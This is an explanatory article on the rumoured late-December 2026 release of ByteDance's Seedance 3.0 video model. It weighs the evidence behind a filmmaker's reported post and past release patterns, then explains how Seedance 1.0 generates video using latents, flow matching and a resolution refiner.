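# ByteDance's Seedance 3.0 video model and its reported December 2026 release

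## What was reported about Seedance 3.0, and by whom

Seedance is a family of AI models from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The models generate video with sound from written descriptions, images, video clips and audio. The newest numbered version, Seedance 2.5, dates from 31 July 2026. On 1 December 2026, TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology, reported in *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* that the company is preparing version 3.0 for the end of the month. According to the article, the filmmaker Junie Lau disclosed the timetable in a social media post on 30 November.

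The TechNode item is three paragraphs long and mostly about Seedance 2.5. For version 3.0, it gives only a rough release date and the name of the person who provided it. TechNode notes in the last sentence that ByteDance has not announced version 3.0's capabilities or a release schedule.

### Seedance inside ByteDance

In the simplest case, a video generation model takes a written description of a scene and generates a clip some seconds long. Seedance users can also supply reference images, clips or audio to fix a character, setting, movement, voice or style, so that, for example, an actor's face stays the same from one shot to the next. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, lists text, images, audio and video as the inputs of Seedance 2.0 in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

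ByteDance Seed, the research group that builds the Seedance models, also builds the company's other foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. Businesses such as studios and app developers buy access from Volcano Engine, which The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation* describes as ByteDance's cloud business, and connect their software to Seedance through an API. The public uses Seedance through ByteDance's apps. Jimeng is its Chinese app for making images and video with AI, and Dreamina is the international counterpart. Dreamina's *Seedance 2.5 For Content Creators* promotes version 2.5 to advertisers and social media creators. The chatbot Doubao and the video editor CapCut also include Seedance.

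ByteDance has released four numbered versions of Seedance so far: 1.0, 1.5 pro, 2.0 and 2.5. "Release" can mean different things, because ByteDance doesn't always make a version available everywhere at once. Pandaily's *ByteDance Unveils Seedance 1.5 Pro* (2025) reported that 1.5 pro was live on Jimeng and Doubao at launch. Version 2.5 arrived in stages. Volcano Engine presented it at its FORCE conference weeks before the public could use it. At launch, it was available on Jimeng and the Pro version of Doubao, but API customers still had to wait, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026). A 4K edition reached its first business testers in the autumn.

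The "late December" forecast could therefore mean a stage presentation, a trial for invited users, or a public release in an app. The reports of Lau's post don't specify which.

### One post and four reports

The earliest timestamped report is *Seedance 3.0新动态* (roughly, "new developments on Seedance 3.0"), which the Chinese technology news site ITBear published at 12:32 on 30 November. If Lau posted on that date, China time, the post was at most about half a day old. ITBear described it as an advance notice from an overseas social platform, named the blogger "Junie Lau" as its author, and gave the release time as late December 2026. Most of the rest of the report is a few lines on Lau's career. ITBear listed its own source only as "the internet".

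CNMO, another Chinese technology site, also ran the story that day, before the financial news site JRJ published a summary crediting it at 15:48. The summary, 金融界's *博主透露字节Seedance 3.0预计2026年12月底推出* (2026), adds one detail to ITBear's version, naming the platform as X (formerly Twitter). It ends with a disclaimer that an AI system generated the text from third-party data and that it is for reference only. JRJ may therefore have published the summary without any reporter looking at the post or at anything besides CNMO's article.

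TechNode published last, at 06:54 UTC on 1 December, about 26 hours after ITBear. It attributed the timetable to "Chinese media reports" but linked only one, CNMO's.

By 1 December, at least four outlets in two languages had reported the same release date. All four reports trace back to a single post by Lau, so if Lau was wrong or guessing, they are all wrong. Together they are no better evidence for the date than the first report alone. It is still fairly safe to believe that Lau posted about Seedance 3.0 and gave late December as the time, because ITBear did not credit CNMO, and people at the two sites may have read the post separately.

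The wording hardened a little on the way. ITBear's headline has 或, "may": the model may come out in late December. JRJ's summary has 预计, "is expected to". By the time the claim reached English, ByteDance "reportedly plans" the release and "is reportedly preparing" it. TechNode kept the hedge, and anyone who writes up a release date in a few lines is likely to compress it in this way. But the grammar changed along with the language. The Chinese items pass on a date from a blogger, while TechNode's headline has ByteDance planning something, and the only evidence for a plan is still the blogger's date. (TechNode could be direct when it had an announcement to go on. On the same day it ran an item on another ByteDance model under the headline "ByteDance launches Seed Audio 1.5".)

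ITBear, JRJ and TechNode all paraphrase Lau's post without quoting a sentence of it. They report only a product name and a time of year from the post, and give no reason for the date. They don't report that Lau had tried the model, spoken to anyone at ByteDance, or seen an invitation or a schedule. They also mention no features, sample clips or price for version 3.0.

JRJ wrote that Lau 透露 the date, and TechNode wrote that Lau "disclosed" it. Both verbs suggest that Lau was revealing inside information. That may be true, but neither outlet offers evidence for it.

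### Junie Lau

Lau is a real and fairly well-documented filmmaker, which sets the claim apart from an anonymous leak. The Sweetshop, the production company that represents her, describes her in *Junie Lau* as a director and production designer who lives in London and Shanghai and makes fashion films, music videos and advertisements. Her best-known AI work is a video for Peter Gabriel's song "The Court", which won a contest run by the makers of the image model Stable Diffusion. Her short film *e^(i\*π) + 1 = 0*, named after Euler's identity, took silver at the AI film festival of the video company Runway. She was also one of about fifty filmmakers who made *Our T2 Remake*, a feature-length AI film that premiered in Hollywood in March 2024. 5050.dev, a site that shows her Gabriel video, points readers to her X account in its profile *Junie Lau*, which is consistent with the platform JRJ named.

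She took up these tools early. In a September 2024 interview, The Sweetshop's *Meet Junie Lau* (2024), she said she made her first AI artwork in February 2022 and named about a dozen programs she had used on two projects, including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Runway's Gen-2 and ElevenLabs. According to her biography, she is a "star artist" in the community of Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, and has close connections with Luma AI and Pika, which make video tools.

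Neither the biography nor the interview mentions ByteDance. The latest date in the biography is March 2024, and the interview is from six months later. ByteDance released the first Seedance model in 2025, so sources from 2024 were unlikely to mention a Seedance testing arrangement, and its absence is almost no evidence about what Lau has done since. There is no documented tie between Lau and ByteDance, but also no good reason to rule one out.

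ITBear wrote that Lau was the first Chinese artist to work officially with Sora, OpenAI's video model. It gave no source, and OpenAI's published lists of artists don't support the claim. When OpenAI first presented outside creators' work with Sora in March 2024, VentureBeat's *OpenAI shows off first examples of third party creators using Sora* named the creators, including the director Paul Trillo, the musician August Kamp and the sculptor Alex Reben. Lau was not among them, and OpenAI did not profile her in its own post on those artists, *Sora first impressions*. A second set of artist features from December 2024, collected under OpenAI's *Stories*, covers Minne Atairu, Lyndon Barrois and the duo Vallée Duhamel.

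ITBear's statement is best treated as unconfirmed, but it may still be right, because OpenAI worked with more artists than it profiled. The makers of the short film *Protopica* told an audience on OpenAI's forum that the company had picked their film for a Sora screening in New York and that they were glad to be working with it again, yet they are on neither list. "Officially" could also cover anything from a paid commission to early access.

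If the Sora partnership were real, it would matter only indirectly. A filmmaker who has had early access from one AI company is more likely to get it from another, so a confirmed partnership would make a similar arrangement with ByteDance somewhat easier to believe, but it would not show that one exists. OpenAI was also ByteDance's competitor in video, so working with OpenAI would not reveal ByteDance's release schedule.

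### What a filmmaker could know in advance

ByteDance does give some outsiders early access to its models, including filmmakers like Lau. When Seedance 2.0 appeared in February 2026, only a few selected Jimeng users could try it at first, according to PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026), which cited a South China Morning Post report. In the autumn trial of Seedance 2.5's 4K edition, Volcano Engine supplied the model to twenty studios and directors around the world, each for a particular production, according to *火山引擎启动Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用*, a 22 October item from the Chinese business site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). The item doesn't name the participants. Lau, who is partly based in Shanghai and has won prizes for her AI films, could plausibly be one of them, but no report lists her as a participant.

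Lau, a London filmmaker, could also have heard about the release through a partner company. The day before Seedance 2.5 launched, a news item listed on DoNews' *Seedance2.5* cited unnamed sources who said that Pika and other overseas platforms would get the model at the same time as ByteDance's own apps. If so, people at Pika knew the date in advance. Lau's biography claims a close connection with Pika, so she might hear about a ByteDance launch before the public does. This doesn't show that she did, and the claim in her biography is more than two years old.

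If Lau has tested an early build of Seedance 3.0, which is a generous assumption, she would know first-hand how long the clips run, how well a face holds up between shots, what the sound is like, and how often the model fails. Testers tell the press this sort of thing. One studio in the 4K trial told TMTPost that the price was lower than it had expected, and that it could make cheap drafts at 480P and regenerate only the shots it liked in 4K.

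A tester, however, can know a release date only if somebody at the company or a partner mentioned it, and that person may have been passing on a target. Even public targets can change. The Decoder reported that Seedance 2.5 was announced at the FORCE conference for early July, but it came out on July 31. Whatever access Lau has, her date is hearsay. It could be well-founded, from an employee who had seen the launch plan that week. She could also have picked it up from other creators, or worked it out from ByteDance's past habits and posted it with more confidence than it deserved.

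The reports don't help a reader choose among these. As reported, Lau's post has only the date. A description of the model would have helped somewhat, because it could be checked against the released model, and several correct details would suggest real access. A tester under a confidentiality agreement might well give only the date, although such agreements usually cover dates too.

### Other pages that use the name "Seedance 3.0"

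The name was in use long before Lau's post. On 17 April 2026, more than three months before version 2.5 came out, a user named Kun Li announced on the blogging site Velog that "Seedance 3.0 AI is here". In *Seedance 3.0 AI*, Li (2026) promised 1080p video with dialogue, music and sound effects from a single prompt, free to try. The AI comics and video site LlamaGen also has an undated page titled *Seedance 3.0 AI Video Generator*. LlamaGen was more careful, calling the model "anticipated" and the page a preview that tracks expected upgrades, though it put this under the heading of a video generator and next to a box for typing prompts.

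Neither page is evidence about Seedance 3.0. In April, Li presented the model as available, but by 1 December ByteDance had still not publicly scheduled its release. Li described the supposed new model as taking text, photos, video clips or a music track, the same inputs as Seedance 2.0. LlamaGen listed better motion, more control through references and longer continuous scenes, which anyone would predict for the next version of any video model.

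Anyone could have guessed the name "Seedance 3.0" from versions 1.0 and 2.0, and a site that publishes a page under that name early could attract people who search for it once rumours start. That motive is a guess, but it would explain both pages without any inside knowledge. Someone who enters "Seedance 3.0" on a video site in December 2026 and gets a clip back has most likely used an older Seedance version or another company's model labelled with that name.

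Such pages somewhat weaken Lau's post as evidence. The name was already in use in April, so only the date in her post could show special knowledge. The pages also make it easy to mistake repetition for confirmation, because a search now returns news items, previews and offers that all seem to agree that Seedance 3.0 exists or soon will.

### What would count as confirmation

A new report is useful as independent evidence only if it could exist without Lau's post. Articles that cite CNMO or TechNode don't meet that standard, however many there are, and neither would a post by a second creator who repeats "late December" without giving a source. If Lau explained how she knows, her claim would be more credible, but it would still come from only one person.

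A ByteDance announcement of Seedance 3.0 would settle the release date and most questions about the model's capabilities if it were like the one for the last launch. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), published on 31 July, opens with "Today, we are officially launching Seedance 2.5" and gives specific limits of 30 seconds per generation and up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references.

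Weaker evidence would be enough to support the December date alone. Volcano Engine could list the model on a conference programme or publish a price for it, Jimeng or Doubao users could find it in the app's menu, or a partner such as Pika could announce that it will carry the model. A report by a journalist who cites people inside ByteDance, rather than a post on X, would be weaker than an announcement, but it would give the date a second source, which it does not yet have.

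Two days after Lau's post, ByteDance released a different Seedance product. *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* (Lignel, 2026) describes Seedance Space, which is based on Seedance 2.5 and makes 180-degree stereoscopic video for the PICO Space Pro, a headset that sells in China from ¥13,499. The use of 2.5 is weak evidence that version 3.0 is not close, even though a company might prefer to show off a new headset with its newest model. Adapting a video model to a headset takes time, and the engineers had to start from a model that already worked, so they would probably have used 2.5 whether its successor was three weeks or six months away.

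## How earlier Seedance release dates and leaks turned out

A late December release would fit ByteDance's earlier pace, but that pace has been too irregular to predict much. The table lists each numbered version's release date and the number of days since the previous one.

| Version | Date | Event | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 June 2025 | Technical paper | – |
| 1.5 pro | 16 December 2025 | Official launch | 188 |
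| 2.0 | 12 February 2026 | Official launch, after a limited preview | 58 |
| 2.5 | 31 July 2026 | Official launch | 169 |
| 3.0 | 21–31 December 2026 | Lau's reported date | 143–153 |

The three known gaps differ so much in length that they are very weak evidence for when the next release will come, including for Lau's date. They average 138 days, and 138 days after 31 July is 16 December, but one gap was 58 days and the other two were at least 169. A standard 95% prediction interval, which assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve, runs from before the launch of 2.5 to the end of November 2027.

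The gaps between earlier releases give no reason to doubt Lau. The shortest was 58 days, and by 5 December, 127 days had already passed since the launch of 2.5. Repeating either of the other two gaps would put version 3.0 on 16 January or 4 February 2027, so a late December release would be slightly early. Counting only whole-number versions, it would be late, because ByteDance took 246 days to get from 1.0 to 2.0 and late December would be 312 to 322 days after 2.0.

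The first of these dates is for a paper, and the others are for product launches. Counting 2.5 from 23 June, when Volcano Engine presented it, would shorten the gap after 2.0 from 169 days to 131 and lengthen the gap before a late-December 3.0 to between 181 and 191 days.

### What "release" has meant

Seedance 2.0 launched in China only days after its preview. Osawa, in *ByteDance debuts Seedance 2.0*, reported that ByteDance had unveiled the model "over the weekend" for selected users of Jimeng and Jianying, CapCut's Chinese counterpart. Since the official launch fell on a Thursday, this was probably the weekend of 7–8 February, four or five days earlier. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*, the worldwide rollout resumed through CapCut only in late March, about six weeks after the Chinese launch, following a pause over copyright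 complaints.

Seedance 2.5 reached its users over nearly five months.

| Stage of Seedance 2.5 | Date in 2026 | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|
| Conference presentation, with business testing under way | 23 June | 38 before |
| Launch on Jimeng and Doubao Pro | 31 July | 0 |
| 4K trial for selected studios and directors | 22 October | 83 after |
| 4K API open to all business customers | 16 November | 108 after |

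The last two dates come from DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a November article on Seedance in film and television. The ordinary API opened between the dates in the second and third rows. On launch day, ByteDance Seed promised it "soon" through BytePlus ModelArk, the company's service for developers abroad, and TechNode reported the same of Ark, the Chinese equivalent. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) cites generation times for the model published by fal, a company that runs other firms' models for developers. Some outside access therefore existed by 24 October.

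This staggered rollout gives one more leak to check. On the eve of the launch, unnamed sources said that Pika and other overseas platforms would get 2.5 at the same time as ByteDance's own apps. ByteDance's launch post mentions "other platforms" without naming them, so the sources may have been right about Pika. They were probably wrong about at least one large customer. Higgsfield, an American company that resells access to many video models, had recently been offering new subscribers seven days of unlimited use once Seedance 2.5 arrived on its service, according to 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*, published on 10 August. (The advertisement could be somewhat older than the article.)

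For version 3.0, whether "release" means a preview or a public launch matters more than whether Lau's date is off by a week. If ByteDance follows the 2.0 pattern, both could happen in the last days of December. If it presents the model in late December and then takes as long as it did with 2.5, the public launch would fall between 28 January and 7 February. Lau could fairly claim to have been right in either case. Companies that need the API and users outside China might have to wait weeks longer.

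### The missed July date

Seedance 2.5 is the best test of how far to trust an advance release date, because ByteDance itself gave the date. At the FORCE conference in Beijing on 23 June, Volcano Engine said that it would formally release the model in early July and that internal testing was nearly over, the business news outlet Caixin (财新网) reported in *字节跳动将发布Seedance 2.5 增强生成时长和分辨率* (2026). The financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reported the same release date and remark about testing in *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). The Next Web added that a test version for businesses was already running.

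Seedance 2.5 came out on 31 July. Even if "early July" extends to the 10th, ByteDance was three weeks late with a product it had described as almost finished, and it had set the target no more than seventeen days ahead. Its launch post gives no reason for the delay. Some outlets had reported the target less precisely. 环球网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (2026) gave only July in its headline, and 车界简览's *视频生成技术演进 AI助力实体产业发展* (2026) still gave July as the announced month on 20 July. Both were right, but only just, since the model came out on the last day of the month.

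Unofficial dates were no more accurate. Caixin mentions speculation in late May that ByteDance would release a new video model in June. The company showed one on stage that month but didn't make it available to the public until the end of July, so the rumour was right only if "release" included the stage presentation. Before the launch, the AI news site NeuronFeed gave the date as 9 July, which was 22 days too early, though it called the date unconfirmed.

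The 9 July date may have been somebody's guess within the window that Volcano Engine had announced. It may equally have been the real internal target, in which case the source was well informed and still wrong. Lau could be wrong in the same way. She posted 21 to 31 days before the period she named, and the plan for 2.5 slipped by at least three weeks when its target date was much closer than that. A three-week delay would move 3.0 to between 11 and 21 January.

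Seedance has missed a release date before, so even a genuine late-December target leaves a good chance of a January release. That was only one miss, though, and its cause may have been specific to that summer.

### Three-minute clips and 4K video

Volcano Engine was far more accurate about Seedance 2.5's features than about its release date. In June it promised clips of up to 30 seconds, up to 50 pieces of reference material, and better editing. The released model matched both numbers (its separate limits on images, video and audio add up to 50). As the company had also promised, users could plan shots with plain, untextured 3D models, a feature ByteDance calls "clay render" referencing.

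Second-hand descriptions were less reliable. NeuronFeed reported output lengths of 30 seconds for a standard scene, 90 for a draft and 180 for a finished video. The first figure was right, but the third was six times what the model can make in one pass. The site had warned readers that the release date was unconfirmed, but it gave no such warning about this figure. The 180 seconds may have been based on extended clips. Users can extend a 30-second clip repeatedly, so five extensions would bring it to 180 seconds, and ByteDance advertises videos of several minutes made this way.

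Reports about resolution were wrong in a different way. A 4K picture has about four times as many pixels as one at 1080p, the common high-definition standard, and a model with "native" 4K generates all of them itself instead of enlarging a smaller picture. At the June conference, Volcano Engine announced native 4K for an upgraded Seedance 2.0. Securities Times reported this, as did the technology site Zhidx (智东西) in *字节掀桌！豆包2.1成本暴砍80%，编程追平Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). In English, The Decoder also attributed native 4K and 10-bit colour (which allows smoother gradients) to 2.0.

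The Next Web assigned both features to 2.5 and put 4K in its headline. Chinese outlets made similar claims on the same day, so translation alone doesn't explain this. 快科技's *豆包视频生成模型Seedance 2.5发布* (2026) reported that the new version supported 4K and that ByteDance had also added it to 2.0. According to Caixin's headline, 2.5 would improve "resolution" as well as length. Reporters were covering two versions of one model at an event with several other launches, and some seem to have conflated the two versions.

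ByteDance's long launch post of 31 July doesn't mention 4K, and EconoTimes reported in October that the maximum resolution of 2.5 had risen from 1080p to 4K. For nearly three months, then, the older model had the higher maximum. The reports of 4K at launch were mistaken, but 2.5 did eventually get it, so a feature predicted for a launch can arrive months later.

ByteDance was the useful source on Seedance 2.5's features, which it described more than five weeks before the public could try the model. No such description of 3.0 exists yet. If ByteDance presents 3.0 before releasing it, the limits it gives on stage will probably hold, but it will be worth checking which version each limit applies to.

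### Signs of a December launch

The best circumstantial reason to expect something in December is that Volcano Engine has held a winter FORCE conference in each of the last two Decembers. *The Byte Volcano Engine Developer Conference is about to begin*, from the financial news service cls.cn, put the 2024 event's developer forum on 19 December, and Zhitong Finance's *Cathay Pacific Haitong* (2025) gave 18–19 December for the next conference. Huanqiu's article calls the June 2026 event the "summer" conference, which suggests that the company still plans two a year.

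Seedance launches have often come close to FORCE conferences, but not always. Version 1.5 pro came out two days before the winter 2025 conference, and Volcano Engine first presented 2.5 at the summer one. But 2.0 came out in February, when no conference was near. If the company keeps its usual dates this year, it could show 3.0 around 18 December and open it to users at the end of the month, much as Lau says.

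There seems to have been no public notice of a winter 2026 conference by 5 December. On the same day in 2025, thirteen days before that year's event, Zhitong Finance was already summarising a securities firm's preview of it. The lack of notice is slight evidence against a conference on the usual dates, and so against a December launch there. A confirmed conference would be only modest evidence for 3.0, since Volcano Engine uses the event to present its whole range. In the 2025 preview, the securities firm expected the focus to be on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

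ByteDance's other recent releases are weaker evidence. It released Seed Audio 1.5 on 1 December and Seed TTS 3.0, a text-to-speech model with more than 1,000 voices, a day later. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed TTS 3.0 with more than 1,000 voices* (2026) says Jimeng and Jianying support the speech model. ByteDance presented the first version of Seed Audio alongside Seedance 2.5 in June, so the new version could be a sign that another Seedance model is coming. But it is at least as likely that the audio teams released their models when they were ready. If ByteDance had been planning a big media launch later in the month, it might have held these two back for it. The "3.0" in the speech model's name isn't evidence that Seedance 3.0 is close either, because each model family has its own numbering.

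The timing of the 4K edition is harder to interpret. Opening its API on 16 November and replacing the model in late December would give the complete version of Seedance 2.5 only five or six weeks as ByteDance's top video product. That seems wasteful, but the company did much the same in the summer, when it announced 4K for Seedance 2.0 on the day it presented 2.5. Seedance 2.5 launched 38 days after that announcement. Counting 38 days from 16 November gives 24 December, but this coincidence is almost no evidence for a release on that date.

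A test version of 3.0, or a model identifier in one of ByteDance's own services, would outweigh all of these signs. Neither TechNode nor JRJ mentions one in its report on Lau's post. Volcano Engine publicly discussed testing 2.5 38 days before its launch. On that schedule, a late-December launch of 3.0 would have needed a similar announcement between 13 and 23 November. But 2.0 went from preview to launch in under a week, so ByteDance could announce nothing until Christmas and still launch 3.0 by Lau's date.

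## How a Seedance model turns text into video

ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the technical paper on the first version, is the fullest public account of how a Seedance model works. Later versions have changed the design. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a network with two branches that generates sound along with the picture, and ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) refers to a "unified" architecture for both. Those two papers describe the method in a few paragraphs and consist mostly of test results. Version 2.5 builds on the architecture of 2.0, according to ByteDance Seed's launch post. It is unknown how much of the 1.0 design remains in version 3.0.

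Seedance 1.0 is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a video remains. The user's text guides every step. The model works on a compressed form of the video, called a latent, and a separate network turns the finished latent into pixels.

### Training clips and captions

ByteDance Seed collected videos from "diverse public and licensed repositories" and cut them into clips of at most 12 seconds. Software found the cuts by detecting abrupt changes between frames. A clip could contain several shots if they belonged together, and the model later learned editing from these multi-shot clips.

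Many of the source videos had logos, watermarks or subtitles, so the pipeline detected these and cropped the frame to avoid them. It removed clips that were blurry, shaky, badly composed or nearly motionless, along with any that classifiers flagged as pornographic, violent or exploitative of children. It kept only the best clip from each group of near-duplicates. ByteDance Seed then reduced the number of clips of the most common subjects and looked for more footage of rare ones. The paper doesn't report how well the filtering worked, but *Seaweed-7B* (2025), ByteDance Seed's paper on a research model, reports that a similar pipeline cut the share of unusable clips from 42% to 2.9%, based on manual checks.

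Each clip also needs a caption, because the model learns from captions how words relate to pictures. ByteDance Seed trained a captioning model on descriptions people wrote in Chinese and English. Its long captions cover what changes in a clip, such as actions and camera movements, and what stays the same, such as a character's appearance or the visual style.

Few users write prompts in that form, so a language model rewrites each prompt as a detailed caption before the video model receives it. ByteDance Seed made this rewriter by training Qwen2.5-14B, an existing language model, on pairs of prompts and captions. The rewrites did not always match the user's request, so the group trained the rewriter further on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

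Rewriting can therefore distort a request before the model generates any video. In tests with Seaweed-7B, ByteDance Seed found that a similar rewriter made videos look better but could make them follow the prompt less closely, especially when the prompt was longer than twelve words. The Seedance 1.0 paper has no comparable test.

### Compressing video into latents

Five seconds of 720p video contain more than 300 million colour values, far too many for the noise-removing network to process directly. Seedance 1.0 compresses them with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks the video and a decoder restores it. The encoder reduces the video by a factor of 4 in time, 16 in height and 16 in width. Each position in the resulting grid holds 48 numbers and stands for a block of 4 frames by 16 × 16 pixels. Since a pixel has three colour values, the ratio of compressed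 to original size is

$$r = \frac{48}{3 \times 4 \times 16 \times 16} = \frac{1}{64}.$$

Take a clip of 1280 × 720 pixels with 121 frames, which lasts about five seconds at 24 frames per second. The encoder treats the first frame separately, so that it can also process a still image as a video of one frame. The other 120 frames become 30 latent frames, which makes 31 in all. Each latent frame is 1280 / 16 = 80 positions wide and 720 / 16 = 45 positions high, so the whole clip has

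$$31 \times 45 \times 80 = 111{,}600$$

latent positions. The network treats each position as one token, the basic unit that a transformer processes. The result agrees with the Seaweed-7B paper, in which ByteDance Seed puts a five-second 720p clip at more than 100,000 tokens.

Many comparable models compress less in the encoder and then merge each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring positions into one token. Seedance 1.0 does all the compression in the encoder and skips the merging. In the Seaweed-7B experiments, this approach trained faster and gave better results than merging with the same number of tokens.

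Compression also limits quality, because the finished video can't be sharper than the decoder can make it. To limit this loss of quality, ByteDance Seed trained the autoencoder to match the original pixels and to score well on a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. The team also trained an opposing network to tell restored video from real video, which pushed the decoder towards convincing texture.

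### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Seedance 1.0 uses a version of diffusion called flow matching. The 1.0 paper describes the training objective only in words. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. It describes the image model Stable Diffusion 3, whose transformer design ByteDance Seed followed.

Let $x_0$ be the latent of a training clip, $\epsilon$ random noise of the same size, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the clip and the noise:

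$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is the clean clip, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. As $t$ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other at the constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. (ByteDance Seed doesn't say that its paths are straight, but *Velocity Scheduled Flow Matching* (2026) describes the straight line as the standard choice in existing models.) The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$, and has to predict the velocity. Training minimises

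$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\| v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

The training program adds a random amount of noise to a clip, has the network predict the direction from the clip to the noise, and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error. The network receives the noisy clip but not the original, so it can't predict well unless it has learned what videos with that caption tend to look like.

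Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and repeatedly takes a small step of size $\Delta$ against the predicted velocity:

$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(z_t, t, c).$$

This is Euler's method, which *Contextual Flow Matching* (2026) describes as a common choice because it is efficient.

A single step from pure noise would produce a blur, even though each training path is straight. The noise is compatible with every clip that fits the caption, and the prediction with the smallest average error points towards the average of them all. After a small step, the mixture contains a faint trace of one particular scene, so the next prediction can be more specific. Every step requires at least one full run of the network, and the number of runs largely determines how much computation a clip needs.

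Training also works better when it uses some noise levels more often than others. The middle of the range is harder because an average is already a good prediction close to $t = 0$ or $t = 1$. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulas for image models. A straight-path formula that sampled middle values of $t$ more often had the best average rank, 1.54, while the same formula with all values equally likely averaged 5.67. Seedance 1.0 uses the same family of distributions for $t$.

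It then shifts $t$ upwards for larger and longer videos. Neighbouring pixels and frames repeat much of the same information, so it takes more noise to hide what a large video shows. For images, Esser and colleagues replace $t$ with

$$t' = \frac{\alpha t}{1 + (\alpha - 1)\,t},$$

where $\alpha$ grows with the square root of the number of pixels. With $\alpha = 3$, the value they settled on for images of 1024 × 1024, a clip that would have been half noise becomes three-quarters noise. ByteDance Seed extended the idea to duration but doesn't give its formula.

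ByteDance Seed trained the model in stages, starting with material that took less compute to process. The first stage used still images at 256 pixels, which taught the model what words refer to. ByteDance Seed then moved to clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames per second, raised the resolution to 640 pixels, and finally raised the frame rate to 24 for smoother motion. The paper doesn't give the length of each stage. For Seaweed-7B, ByteDance Seed spent 37.5% of the training steps on images alone and 12.5% on 720p video.

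### Attention in space and time

The network that predicts the velocity is a transformer, the design also used in language models, so the system is called a diffusion transformer. Its central operation is attention, in which each token takes in information from other tokens. If every token in the five-second 720p clip attended to every other, each layer would compare about 12.5 billion pairs. Doubling the clip's length would quadruple that number, which is one reason long clips take so much computation to generate.

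Seedance 1.0 avoids this by alternating between two kinds of layer. In a spatial layer, tokens attend only to tokens in the same latent frame. For the example clip, that makes 31 × 3,600², or about 402 million pairs, one thirty-first of the full number. In a temporal layer, tokens attend across all the frames, but only within a window that covers part of the picture. Information can still get from the top left of one frame to the bottom right of a later one, but only by passing through both kinds of layer. The paper doesn't give the window size, so the total saving is unknown.

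A language model converts the caption into text tokens. Text and visual tokens have separate sets of weights, a design that Esser and colleagues found better than the alternatives they tried on images. The text tokens take part in attention with the visual tokens only in the spatial layers, so a phrase about movement, such as "she turns and runs", can affect the temporal layers only through changes that the spatial layers have already made to the visual tokens.

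This division probably reduced quality somewhat. In ByteDance Seed's tests for Seaweed-7B, window attention had a lower error than full attention early in training, but full attention did better later. The group also compared full attention in every layer with a network in which every other layer used only spatial attention. Human raters noticed little difference in text-to-video, but full attention made motion more consistent and natural when the model started from an image. The savings may well have been worth it for a commercial service, though that could change as ByteDance gets more computing power.

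### Text, images and several shots in one model

Seedance 1.0 uses the same weights for text-to-video and image-to-video. Along with the noisy latent, the network receives a second set of frames and a mask of ones and zeros. If the user supplies a starting image, the second set's first frame is that image, and the mask marks it as given. If there is only text, all the frames in the second set are blank. ByteDance Seed mixed these cases during training, with image-to-video making up 20% of the tasks at first.

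In a later stage, the group raised that share to 40% and used clips with better composition and livelier motion. It also wrote a short caption for each clip that described only the movement, since the first frame already shows what everything looks like. For Seaweed-7B, ByteDance Seed had instead split off a separate image-to-video model and given it a share of 50–75%.

For clips with several shots, each shot has its own caption, and the captions alternate with the visual tokens in one long sequence. A position code marks each visual token's place in time, height and width, and each text token's place in the sequence. ByteDance Seed took part of this approach from *Long Context Tuning for Video Generation* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which extended models trained on single shots to whole scenes by letting attention cover all the shots at once. In Seedance 1.0, a character can keep the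 same face after a cut because the model generates both shots in the same run, and tokens from one shot can use information from the other.

### Raising the resolution

The main model generates video only at 480p. A second diffusion model, the refiner, then produces the 720p or 1080p version. ByteDance Seed started the refiner from a copy of the main model and trained it to take the low-resolution video as an extra input. The system enlarges the 480p video to the target size and feeds it to the refiner along with fresh noise, which the refiner removes to produce a sharper version of the same scene.

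The token counts show why using two models takes less computation than using one. A five-second clip at 864 × 480 pixels, a usual widescreen size for 480p, has 31 × 54 × 30 = 50,220 latent positions, or tokens. At 1080p, with the height rounded up to a multiple of 16, it has 31 × 120 × 68 = 252,960. That is five times as many tokens and, under full attention, about 25 times as many token pairs, so it makes sense to work out the people, movements and camera angles at the smaller size.

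Seedance 1.0 produces 1080p video by refining a 480p version, so its output isn't strictly "native" 1080p. The refiner adds detail that the 480p version never had, which ordinary enlargement doesn't do. But it has to stay close to its input, so it is probably better at correcting a smeared face than at fixing a shot where an actor walks through a table.

### Fine-tuning and human preferences

The training described so far produces a model that imitates its clips, including the mediocre ones. ByteDance Seed then fine-tuned the model on a smaller set of excellent videos with captions that people had checked. The group chose these videos from several hundred categories of style, motion and other attributes. It trained separate copies of the model on different parts of the set, then merged them into one.

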